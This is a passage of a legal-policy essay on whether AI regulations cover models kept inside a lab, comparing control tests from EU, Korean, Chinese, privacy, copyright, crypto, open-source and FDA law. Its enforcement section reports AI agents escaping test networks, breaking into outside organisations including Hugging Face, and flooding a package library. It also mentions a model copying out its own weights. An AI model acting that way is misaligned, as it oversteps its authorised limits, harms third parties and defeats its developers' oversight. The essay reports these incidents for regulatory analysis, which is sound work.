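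The guidelines also give a rule of thumb that someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A closed lab that keeps its training figures secret could therefore leave its customers with a lower cutoff. A modifier who exceeds the cutoff has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

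Here the Commission comes close to using developer control as a test. Many closed labs let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an online interface. The customer supplies examples, but the training runs on the lab's servers and the lab keeps the modified weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or the customer made the modification. The lab would usually remain responsible under that test. A company that downloads Alder's published weights and retrains them on its own machines has clearly made the modification itself.

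### What the Commission can make binding

The Commission's guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because only the Commission enforces the model rules, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In competition cases, EU courts have held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines without giving reasons. A lab that relied on the list of examples would therefore have some protection.

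| Instrument | Legal force | What it can change for an internal-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the Act | Binding | Whether the Act covers it; only the EU's legislators can amend them |
| Recitals | Help courts interpret the articles | How a court reads "placing on the market" |
| Delegated acts | Binding | The compute threshold and other measures of systemic risk |
| Implementing acts | Binding | Procedures for evaluations and fines; whether the code of practice applies generally |
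| Guidelines | Not binding on providers or courts | When the Commission treats internal use as marketing |
| Code of practice | Voluntary | What a signatory does about a model that the Act covers |

The Commission can adjust the Act's 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks by delegated act as technology changes, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. It has no such power over the phrase "placing on the market", so it can make binding rules on how powerful a model must be, but not on whether the Act covers a model that has not been marketed. On that question, it can only publish its view and defend it in court. US agencies are in much the same position after *Loper Bright*, although the Commission has at least addressed internal use directly in its guidance.

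The code of practice goes further into what labs do in-house. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes a commitment that signatories will proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. The code's glossary counts the signatory's own use of a model as use. This commitment is stricter than the US state laws, which only require developers to describe their review. Signatories must also report how a model has been used to develop or oversee other models, and must treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk.

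Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta signed nothing. The code can't extend the Act's scope, so a signatory that considered an internal-only model outside the Act could argue that the code's commitments didn't apply to that model either. If the Commission approved the code through an implementing act, the code would gain general validity across the EU, but developers could still make the same argument.

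### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. It describes one set of requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and another to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

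By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had broken into outside organisations, according to a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) repeats the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without verifying it. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office reportedly found insufficient. The Office asks developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of. Some lawyers say testing falls under the Act's research exemption.

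Those lawyers have a point about tests before marketing, but the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A model that leaves its test network and enters another company's computers is operating in real conditions. Even so, an accidental escape is hard to describe as such testing, because the Act defines the term as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, held outside the laboratory to gather data. The AI Office has a more promising argument when one of the models is already on the market, because the provider must then manage that model's risks throughout its life.

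OpenAI released one of the models involved in the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI's report therefore had to cover the unreleased model too. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. If only the unreleased model had been involved, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report it.

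It was also uncertain whether the break-in was a "serious incident". Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems and later reused it for models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers tend to read "property" as physical things, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model". That could mean only attacks on a model, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that it includes attacks by a model, because the guidelines mention a model copying out its own weights. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May, in which its agents flooded a public library of software packages. The institute suspects that legal uncertainty was part of the reason.

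The AI Office would have more trouble with Rowan than with OpenAI. It can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, but a lab with nothing on the market could deny being a provider. The Commission would then have to establish that the lab is covered before it could get the information. Some of its remedies, such as recalling a model from the market, also wouldn't work on a model that was never placed on it. An order to add safeguards would make more sense.

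EU legislators have since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Omnibus postpones the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. In-house tools such as Cedar's therefore won't have to meet the high-risk rules until December 2027. None of these changes settles whether the Act covers an internal-only model.

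### South Korea's threshold is in a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of very large AI systems throughout their life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to send the results to the science ministry. The statute leaves the amount of training compute that triggers these duties to a presidential decree, which the government can adopt without a vote in the National Assembly.

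The enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's lives and rights. When the act took effect, the ministry said it knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the test, so the safety duties applied to no known model. With a threshold of 10^25 and no further conditions, the same statute would have covered many models already on sale.

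This is a large power, but it doesn't let the government extend the act to a closed lab like Rowan. The act places its duties on AI businesses, which either develop AI and provide it to others or use someone else's AI to provide products and services. Rowan does neither, so even lowering the threshold to 10^20 operations wouldn't cover it. The decree sets the amount of computing and doesn't redefine a business, and South Korea's constitution allows a presidential decree to regulate only matters that a statute has specifically delegated.

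Juniper provides AI, and the act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market, so Juniper's hosted model could qualify. As with the US Kill Switch bill, it is unclear whether selling one model also brings a company's other models, including Juniper's hidden one, under the law. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

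### China exempts services the public can't use

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They expressly exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there.

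The agencies' April 2023 draft was broader. Its scope clause mentioned researching and developing generative AI products as well as using them to serve the public, which left some doubt about whether development alone could bring a company under the rules. The final version dropped research and development from that clause and added the exemption.

A lab in Rowan's position would therefore be exempt in China however powerful its model was. Birch, which sells access to one model and keeps a stronger one for its engineers, would have duties only for the first. If the service it sells could shape public opinion or mobilise people, Birch would also have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures don't define "the public", so a lab that sold access only to a few businesses could argue that it was exempt too.

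The limit makes sense for rules mainly about content, because text that only a company's engineers see can't spread rumours or shape public opinion. The limit makes much less sense for the risk that a model escapes supervision.

Chinese regulators could change this more easily than their counterparts in New York or Brussels, because the exemption is in measures they wrote and can amend themselves. Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 may give them a firmer basis for doing so. A new article commits the state to stronger AI risk monitoring and safety supervision, and it is not limited to public services. But the article is a statement of policy and does not itself require a lab to assess, report or shut down an in-house model.

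## How other technology laws decide who is in control

A legislature that wants to use developer control in an AI law can draw on existing tests. Privacy, copyright, financial and software laws already divide duties among companies that share a system, and judges have often had to decide which company was in control.

Other technology laws decide who is in control by considering legal right, practical ability or actual exercise. A company has a legal right to control something if a contract, licence or statute entitles it to give orders. It has practical ability if its orders would work, even if it isn't entitled to give them, and it exercises control when it gives them. For example, a landlord whose lease allows inspections has the right to enter a flat, a neighbour with a spare key has the ability to enter, and the tenant actually enters every day. A closed lab usually meets all three tests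 for its own model, so the choice of test matters most when the lab shares the model, licenses it or loses control of it.

### Privacy law looks for whoever decides why and how

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller" of personal data (information about an identifiable person). The controller is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing the data, alone or jointly with others. Processing covers almost any use of data, including collecting, storing and deleting it. A company that handles data only on a controller's behalf, such as a payroll firm, is a "processor" and has fewer duties. Possession doesn't decide who the controller is, so the payroll firm's client can be the controller even if the firm holds all the files.

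The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this idea broadly in three rulings on the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive with nearly the same definition. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed tracking files on visitors' devices and gave the company anonymous statistics about them. The company never received any personal data. The Court still held that it was a joint controller with Facebook, because it had set up the page that let Facebook collect the data and could choose filters, such as age and location, that shaped the statistics.

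The *Jehovah's Witnesses* ruling, a month later, concerned members in Finland who preached door to door and kept notes on the people they met, including their beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community said it had not required the notes and had no access to them. The Court held that the community could be a joint controller with its members because it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. The Court did not require proof that the community had seen the notes or given written instructions.

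*Fashion ID* (2019) concerned a German clothes retailer that put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The Court held that the retailer was a joint controller of the collection and transmission of the data, because it had chosen to embed the button for its own commercial benefit, but not of what Facebook did with the data afterwards. Control under EU privacy law therefore has to be assessed separately for each operation.

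An AI law could borrow this test and replace "processing personal data" with "training or running a model". Rowan, the invented lab with one in-house model and no revenue, would then clearly be a controller, because it decides what its staff use the model for and how the model runs. Birch decides how its hosted model runs and each customer decides what to use it for, so they would probably be joint controllers. Alder, which publishes its weights, would be the controller of its training run and of any copy on its own machines, but not of the copies that strangers run. Classifying these activities separately is more precise than classifying Alder once for everything it does.

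The GDPR can also apply directly to an in-house model. Its duties begin when someone processes personal data, so they can apply to a lab that trains a model on such data even if it never releases the model.

One weakness of the analogy is that joint control spreads very easily. If choosing filters for a fan page is enough for joint control, a shop that writes instructions for a customer-service chatbot would share control of the model behind it. The Court has said joint controllers need not bear equal responsibility, but it has not given a formula for dividing it. This is manageable for privacy duties, because the shop can at least tell its customers what happens to their data, but the shop could not assess whether the model might help someone build a weapon.

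A more serious problem is that the test assumes a person chose the purpose. If Rowan's model starts copying files for a purpose nobody at Rowan chose, no one has "determined" it. The GDPR treats a processor that goes beyond its instructions as the controller, which works because the processor is a company that can pay a fine. A model can't pay one, so an AI law would need a different test that assigns the model's conduct to whoever decided to run it.

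### Copyright law requires more than a delete button

The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects websites from paying damages for what their users upload, as long as they meet certain conditions. This protection is called a safe harbour. A site must remove infringing material when the copyright owner complains, and it can lose the protection if it gains a direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the "right and ability to control".

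Viacom, a television and film company, sued YouTube in 2007 for more than $1 billion over clips of its programmes. YouTube could delete any clip, and its terms of service entitled it to. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York held that control required "something more" than this. The safe harbour obliges sites to remove material on request, so every site that qualifies must be able to remove it. If that ability alone amounted to control, meeting one condition of the safe harbour would help to disqualify a site under another.

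The court suggested that "something more" could mean exerting substantial influence on what users do. Its example was a company that ran an age-check service for adult websites and gave those sites detailed instructions on layout and content. The case went back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2013 that YouTube did not have such influence, and the two companies settled the next year. The same appeals court still applied a demanding standard in January 2025, when it held that Vimeo, another video site, lacked control even though its staff promoted some videos, demoted others and banned whole categories.

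Outside the safe harbour, a test with nearly the same wording is easier to meet. Under the ordinary rule of vicarious liability, a company can be responsible for infringement that it profits from and has the right and ability to supervise. In 2001 another appeals court held that Napster, a music-sharing service, probably met this test, largely because it could block users and had reserved the right to close their accounts. YouTube had the same powers over its users, but courts read the phrase more narrowly in the safe harbour because it served a different purpose there. They might well interpret "control" in an AI law according to its purpose too.

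Under *Viacom*, Birch's power to suspend a customer would not by itself amount to control of what the customer does with Birch's model. But Birch has also trained the model, taught it which requests to refuse, written its standing instructions and filtered its answers, which looks much more like substantial influence. A cloud company that hosts Alder's published model without changing it is closer to YouTube. The copyright test therefore separates a developer from a host better than a test based on who can switch the model off, since both can switch it off.

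The copyright test, however, is a poor fit for a shutdown law. Courts required more than the ability to remove content in order to avoid a contradiction that exists only in the safe harbour. A law like the AI Kill Switch bill is about the ability to stop a model, so the kind of power that was insufficient in *Viacom* would be the relevant one. The copyright test also concerns what outside users do, and an internal-only model has no outside users.

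A test of substantial influence could also create a bad incentive. Close supervision is evidence of influence, so a website may be safer from liability if it supervises its users less. Congress reduced this incentive by providing that the safe harbour does not depend on monitoring. An AI law that covered only labs with substantial influence over their models would give labs a reason to supervise those models less, even though regulators should worry most about unsupervised models.

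### Software that nobody can change

Cryptocurrency law has come closest to addressing whether building a system means controlling it. Owners move cryptocurrency with a secret key, and a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, records each transfer. In the United States, a business that transmits money for others must check for money laundering and register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

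FinCEN's 2019 guidance lists four factors for deciding when a company that provides cryptocurrency wallets is a money transmitter: who owns the value, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment system, and whether the company has "total independent control" over the value. A company that holds its customers' keys can move their money and has to register, while one that only supplies software for people to hold their own keys does not. A company that holds a second key also doesn't have to register if it can't complete a transfer without the customer's key.

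Tornado Cash made this distinction harder to apply. It is a mixer, a tool that hides the path of a payment by pooling many people's money. For example, a user can deposit 100 units of the currency ether, receive a secret code, and later use it to withdraw the same amount to a different address. The pools are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that run automatically. According to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the developers could at first change the pools' code. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove the pools.

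North Korean hackers used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money, and the Treasury's sanctions office blacklisted it in 2022. Six users sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for them in November 2024. The statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that ownership includes the power to keep others from using it. Nobody could keep others from using Tornado Cash's pools, which kept running throughout the sanctions. The judges relied on *Loper Bright* to interpret "property" themselves. The office had its own broad definition, but the court held that every example in it was also something a person could own.

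The Fifth Circuit's Tornado Cash ruling does not help developers who keep some power over their software. The court noted that Tornado Cash also used contracts that its developers could still change or disconnect, and it treated these differently. *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, adds that many groups running decentralised networks have kept some control, so the reasoning would probably not protect them.

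A closed lab is the opposite case, because it can change, restrict or delete its model whenever it likes. Published weights look more like the pools, since Alder can't recall them, but the resemblance is only partial. Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of a single program that everyone shares, so nobody controls the pools. Alder keeps its own copy of the model and gives strangers theirs, and every copy runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. An open-weight model therefore has many controllers, each with power over one copy.

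The contrast also shows a risk in an AI law that excuses developers who can't control what they built. The developers of Tornado Cash made their software uncontrollable on purpose, and the court held that the government could not block it. A legislature would not want to let a lab escape the law by deliberately giving up control of a powerful model.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

*Van Loon* was about the Tornado Cash software. Roman Storm, who helped build it, faced criminal charges, including conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. He argued that Tornado Cash never controlled its users' money and so could not transmit it.

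Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected the argument in September 2024. Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* summarises the ruling as holding that the criminal statute requires some role in facilitating and transferring funds, but not control of them. Prosecutors had argued that Congress could have written a control requirement into the statute but did not. Protos' *Judge rules crypto protocols can be money transmitters without control* reports that the judge also described control as only one of four tests for money transmission, which matches the list in FinCEN's guidance.

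The ruling surprised developers who had relied on that guidance. *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev’s motion to dismiss*, by Coin Center, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting Storm, identifies roughly four definitions of money transmission in the criminal statute, the Bank Secrecy Act, FinCEN's regulations and the guidance. The judge relied on the statutes, which Coin Center argues was a mistake because the Bank Secrecy Act imposes no duties until the Treasury writes regulations under it. This argument is reasonable for the charge of failing to register, but weaker for the separate charge of knowingly moving criminal money, which, as Coin Center accepts, does not depend on the regulations.

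Prosecutors later narrowed the case. According to Raymond and Akbari's *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness* (2025), prosecutors dropped the failure-to-register theory in May 2025, after a change in Justice Department policy. They still charged Storm with conspiring to transmit money known to come from crime or meant to support it. A jury convicted him of that later in 2025 but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm then asked the judge for an acquittal. According to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, a hearing in April 2026 ended without a decision, and prosecutors asked for a retrial in October on the two remaining charges.

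Much of the government's case concerned what the developers kept doing after they gave up control of the pools. Steptoe's *DOJ Trims Charges in Tornado Cash Case* notes the allegation that they ran a website that made the mixer easier to use, and suggests that prosecutors may treat less involved developers differently. At the April hearing, prosecutors argued that Storm had helped money launderers and profited from them. The defence replied that maintaining a lawful tool does not make someone responsible for the criminals who use it.

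If courts treated AI developers the same way, Alder could not assume that publishing its weights ended its responsibility. It might be held responsible for a website it ran to help people use the model, even though it could not control their copies. But the Storm case is weak evidence for how to define who an AI law covers. It concerns a crime that depends on what the defendant knew, whereas safety duties such as testing and reporting have to apply before anyone knows of a crime. The case is more useful for showing that a control test may not protect the people who rely on it if it exists only in guidance.

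### Bills that define a "non-controlling" developer

Storm's supporters in Congress want to put the control test into a statute. The *Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act of 2026*, S. 3611, comes closer than any other current US bill to defining developer control. Senators Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced it on 12 January. It would exempt a "non-controlling developer or provider" from the rules for money transmitters.

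Under the bill, a developer is non-controlling if it meets all of these conditions "in the regular course of operations":

- It has no legal right to control, start or complete transactions in users' assets without someone else's approval.
- It has no "unilateral and independent ability" to do so.

A developer counts as controlling a customer's money if it has either the legal right or the ability to move it. A developer that holds the customer's key has control even if it has promised never to use the key. So does one that may lawfully move the money but has lost the key. It does not matter whether the developer has ever moved any money.

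The word "unilateral" matters most for companies that share power. If two firms each hold one of the two keys needed for a transfer, neither would seem to have control, even though together they could empty the account. The phrase "regular course of operations" could exempt a developer whose override works only in emergencies. The definition also uses the word "control" to define control, but the verbs around it, "initiate upon demand" and "effectuate", make the meaning fairly clear.

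The protection has narrowed since the first version in 2018. Coin Center's *The BRCA is ready to become law* explains that the original would have excluded non-controlling developers from the whole category of "financial institution". Critics pointed out that a securities broker could have avoided its ordinary duties by doing business on a blockchain. Later versions mention only money transmission and similar registration rules. After police and prosecutors raised concerns, the Senate Banking Committee added an exception for anyone who specifically intends to move money they know to be criminal. A prosecution like Storm's could still go ahead, but the government would have to prove that intent.

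In *Lummis, Wyden Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Blockchain Developers*, from Senator Lummis's office, Wyden argues that people who write code should not have to follow the same rules as exchanges and brokers. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Code Is Not a Crime Moment* (2026), the House bill H.R. 7332 has a similar aim and was with the Judiciary Committee in late February.

The Senate text also became section 604 of a much larger bill on digital assets, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), which deals with control in three ways. Section 604 defines control in the statute. Another provision sets out a test and leaves the consequences to agencies. The Senate Banking Committee's May 2026 text does not define a third term, "coordinated control", and adopts whatever meaning the SEC gives it by rule.

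The middle approach concerns trading protocols, programs that let people exchange digital assets without handing them to a broker. Croke Fairchild's *The (Non)Decentralized Trading Protocol* (2026) explains that a protocol would lose its "decentralized" status if it met any of three conditions. One is that a person, or a group acting in concert, has the authority to "control or materially alter" how it works. That authority can come from a contract, an understanding, a relationship "or otherwise", much as in the SEC's Rule 405 on corporate control. Two firms that each held one key would still meet this condition if they were working together. The Block's *Senate Republicans unveil revised crypto bill ahead of key Clarity Act vote* (2026) reported that the September draft would require such protocols to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which would write rules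 with the Treasury.

The CLARITY Act has not become law. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, and the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version in May 2026 by 15 to 9. On 15 September the bill won 49 of the 60 votes it needed to reach debate on the Senate floor. MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026) reports that two House Democrats said they expected to negotiate a new version after their party takes control of Congress in January.

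Senator-elect Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, wants the SEC and the CFTC to use the failed bill as a blueprint for their own rules rather than wait, according to MeriTalk's *Barr Looks to SEC, CFTC to Advance Crypto Regulation* (2026). The agencies could probably borrow some of its definitions for markets they already regulate. But a rule from either agency would not change the criminal statute that Judge Failla interpreted, so developers would still lack the protection in section 604.

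An AI law could adapt the Senate definition by replacing "transactions" with running, changing or stopping a model. Rowan and Birch would then be controlling developers whether or not they had released anything, and Alder would be non-controlling for other people's copies. The law would also have to drop the word "unilateral". A careful lab may require two people, or the lab and its cloud provider, to approve any copying of the weights, and that precaution should not take the lab outside the law.

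Control over money also differs from control over a model in deeper ways. The bill protects developers from duties meant for the intermediary who holds the money. An internal-only model has no intermediary, so only the developer could perform the duties. A transfer of money either requires a given key or doesn't, whereas control over a model comes in degrees. For example, a lab may be able to switch a model off but not to stop it from deceiving its users. A customer's money also doesn't move unless someone uses the key, while a model may act without an instruction for each step.

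### Open-source software and duties nobody can perform

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The developer often has no contact with the people who run it. Lawmakers who picture one company selling one product can therefore write duties that an open-source project cannot carry out.

California's 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act requires providers of operating systems to ask for a user's age when setting up an account and to pass an age range to apps. Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that this suits Apple or Microsoft, which have accounts and engineers to build such a system. Some versions of Linux, a free operating system, are maintained by volunteers and may have no central accounts. The act also seemed to make people who contributed code responsible for the finished product.

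Legislators revised the text in 2026 after open-source groups objected. The duties now apply to complete consumer apps and operating systems, not to components. The revision also excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or app under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater concludes that, in general, duties should follow what an actor actually knows and controls.

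The licence is a convenient stand-in for control because anyone can read it, but the two are not the same. An open licence grants permission, but the publisher may keep important rights. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company had copied parts of a free model-railway program into a commercial product without crediting its makers and describing the changes, as the licence required. A US appeals court held that breaking those conditions could infringe copyright. The publisher therefore had a legal right over copies that he had no practical way to find or delete.

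The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for products that contain software, ties those duties more closely to what open-source organisations do. It largely exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, such as non-profit foundations, that give sustained support to software meant for commercial use without being its manufacturer. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but it has to report actively exploited flaws only to the extent that it takes part in developing the software. Stewards cannot be fined under the act, while manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

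This is a useful model of partial duties for AI. A law could require Alder to document its model, accept reports of flaws and warn users, without requiring it to police users' copies. But if Alder publishes weights to win customers for a paid service, it looks more like a manufacturer than a steward. A licence-based exemption would also need to apply to the published copies and not to the company, or Alder might claim it for a hosted service that it controls completely.

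The comparison with open-source software fails because a warning does less to prevent misuse of an AI model. When a steward announces a software flaw, most users want to install the fix, but someone who misuses a model wants to keep the flaw and will go on using the old copy. The rights an open licence preserves may also be weaker for AI, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. The sympathetic case for California's revision rested on small volunteer teams with no accounts to manage, which does not describe a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

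Neither law gives much guidance on models used only inside a lab. California's exemption concerns software that people distribute, and the Cyber Resilience Act applies to products that reach the market. A lab that uses its model only internally would fall outside both, however much control it has over the model.

### When right, ability and exercise come apart

The four bodies of law combine the three tests in different ways:

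| Rule | What counts | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Deciding why and how to process data, even without access to it | Exercise |
| US copyright safe harbour | The right and ability to control infringement, plus something like substantial influence over users | All three, in effect |
| FinCEN's 2019 guidance | Total independent control over customers' value, as one of four factors | Ability |
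| S. 3611 | A legal right, or the ability to act alone | Right or ability |
| CLARITY Act's test for trading protocols | Authority to control or alter a protocol, alone or in concert | Right or ability |
| California's age-attestation revision | An open licence takes the distributor out | Right given up |
| Cyber Resilience Act's stewards | Sustained support for an open-source product | Exercise |

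Legal right is usually the easiest to prove, because it is written in a document both sides can read. It is also the easiest to rearrange, since a lab could assign its rights in a model to a separate foundation and keep running the model as before. The EU's Court of Justice avoided this problem in its privacy rulings by looking at what the organisations did, so a contract that names someone else as controller does not settle who the controller is.

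Practical ability is harder to give up by contract. But it changes as systems change, and more people have it than a legislature may expect. A cloud company, a senior engineer with the right password and a thief with a copy of the weights can all run a lab's model. A law based on ability alone would need some way to choose among them. Under FinCEN's guidance, the choice also depends on who owns the value.

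A test based on whether a company actually exercised control fits most people's sense of responsibility, since it identifies those who made the decisions. But evidence of exercise builds up only as a company acts, so the test suits a court assigning blame after the fact. A regulator that wants a safety plan before a model runs has to rely on what the developer is entitled or able to do. The test also leaves out a company that could have intervened and didn't, even though that company may be the one most at fault.

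SB 1047 did not specify what kind of control it meant by "controlled by the developer". If a statute names more than one kind, its reach can depend on whether it joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose a lab sells a model to another company, along with every legal right over it, but keeps a working administrator's password. The lab would not be covered by a statute that requires the right *and* the ability to control the model, as the copyright safe harbour is worded. If the statute requires only the right *or* the ability, as S. 3611 in effect does, the lab would be covered until it gave up the password.

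## Agency rules that tried to reach in-house and private systems

Legislatures wrote most of those tests, and courts interpreted them. In other fields, companies and regulators have fought over rules that agencies added later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to extend a medical device law to tests that laboratories keep in-house, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended a telephone law to the internet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had to defend its definition of a self-driving car against companies that kept a human watching the road. New York City wrote a rule that narrowed its own law on hiring software.

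### Tests that never leave the laboratory

Many hospitals and commercial laboratories design diagnostic tests that only they perform. Regulators call these laboratory-developed tests. Other companies package test materials as kits and sell them to laboratories. The FDA regulates the kits as medical devices, but for decades it generally did not regulate the in-house tests.

This is probably the closest precedent for an internal-only model, because what worries regulators stays with the organisation that made it. The match isn't exact, because outside doctors order the tests and rely on the results. That makes the laboratory a little more like Birch, the invented company that sells access to a hosted model, than like Rowan, whose only model serves its own staff.

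The FDA's power over devices comes from a statute that defines them to include an instrument, a machine, an implant, an "in vitro reagent" (a substance for testing samples outside the body) and any "other similar or related article". When Congress expanded device regulation in 1976, laboratories mostly ran in-house tests by hand, in small numbers and within one hospital. The FDA chose not to enforce the device rules against these tests.

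The tests then grew into a national business while the agency hesitated. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, describes several attempts to regulate them. The FDA drafted a policy in 1992 and dropped it after laboratories objected. In 2014 it proposed phasing in regulation over nine years, but in 2016 a House committee told it to stop and work with Congress on new legislation. Congress considered several bills and passed none.

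In May 2024 the FDA, acting on its own, added ten words to its regulation so that diagnostic products were devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests* (2024) argued that the statute does not distinguish between kinds of manufacturer, and that modern in-house tests rely on complex software and guide critical decisions for many more patients. The agency's main estimate put the benefits at $3.51 billion a year and the costs at $1.29 billion. The rule would have covered about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories, in stages over four years.

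### A product and a service

Laboratories sued within the month, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of a federal trial court in Texas, set the rule aside. He held that a device is a physical product and that a laboratory-developed test is a service. Similarly, a radiologist who reads an X-ray relies on a machine that the FDA regulates but does not become a device manufacturer by reading it.

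The FDA had argued that a laboratory's chemicals, instruments and other items work together as a "test system", which is a device no matter who assembles it. Jordan answered that the agency had invented the term. He distinguished a set of articles packaged for sale, such as a COVID-19 test kit, from tools that professionals temporarily bring together to deliver a service. He thought the FDA's reasoning would make almost any medical procedure count as making a device.

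He also noted that Congress had regulated laboratories separately in 1967 and again in 1988, through a programme that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) now runs. He reasoned that the 1988 law would have been largely pointless if the FDA had already held power over in-house tests since 1976. And because breaking the device law can be a crime, the FDA's reading implied that a whole profession had been breaking the law for nearly fifty years, protected only because the agency chose not to enforce it.

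The FDA had a decent reply to the argument about the second statute. Regulators use the laboratory law to check how well staff perform a test, and device law to check whether the test's design gives meaningful results. A badly designed test can fail a patient even when experts run it. Papagiannopoulos notes that no federal rule now provides for a design check on most in-house tests. But this reply supports action by Congress better than it supports the FDA's reading of the word "device". The government did not appeal, and FDA (2025) deleted the ten words in a notice that September.

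Jordan didn't need the major questions doctrine because he thought the text was clear enough. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won before *Loper Bright*, when a court could accept a permissible reading even if it was not the best one.

A lab could use the same distinction if an agency tried to extend an older product law to AI. Birch's customers receive answers but never the model, so Birch could say that it sells a service. Rowan sells nothing, and its staff only use a tool in their work. Only Alder, which publishes its weights, clearly hands over a product. The older law would then miss closed labs entirely, as Rule A did in the invented deployment law.

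The distinction would help a lab much less against a statute written for AI. Jordan's reasoning depended on a list of physical objects, but the recent AI laws regulate a "model" or a "system" by name. Weights are also a lasting file that a developer can store, copy and test, so they are harder to describe as a temporary collection of tools. No separate federal programme inspects in-house AI, so a lab couldn't argue that Congress had already assigned its oversight to another programme.

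The FDA's long silence also hurt its case. Officials told the court that they had claimed the power since 1977, but Jordan found no such claim before 1992. An agency with a new AI law can avoid this by stating its reading of the law early. For example, if New York's office thinks that a sister company is a "third party", it would do better to say so in its first rule, before corporate groups build their operations around the opposite assumption.

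### What the FDA can still regulate

Although the FDA lost power over laboratory-developed tests, it still claims power over components, distributed kits and some software, according to Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* (2026). A laboratory that buys its chemicals and instruments from a manufacturer therefore depends on products that the FDA regulates. An AI regulator without power over in-house models might similarly regulate what a lab buys, such as chips or rented computing.

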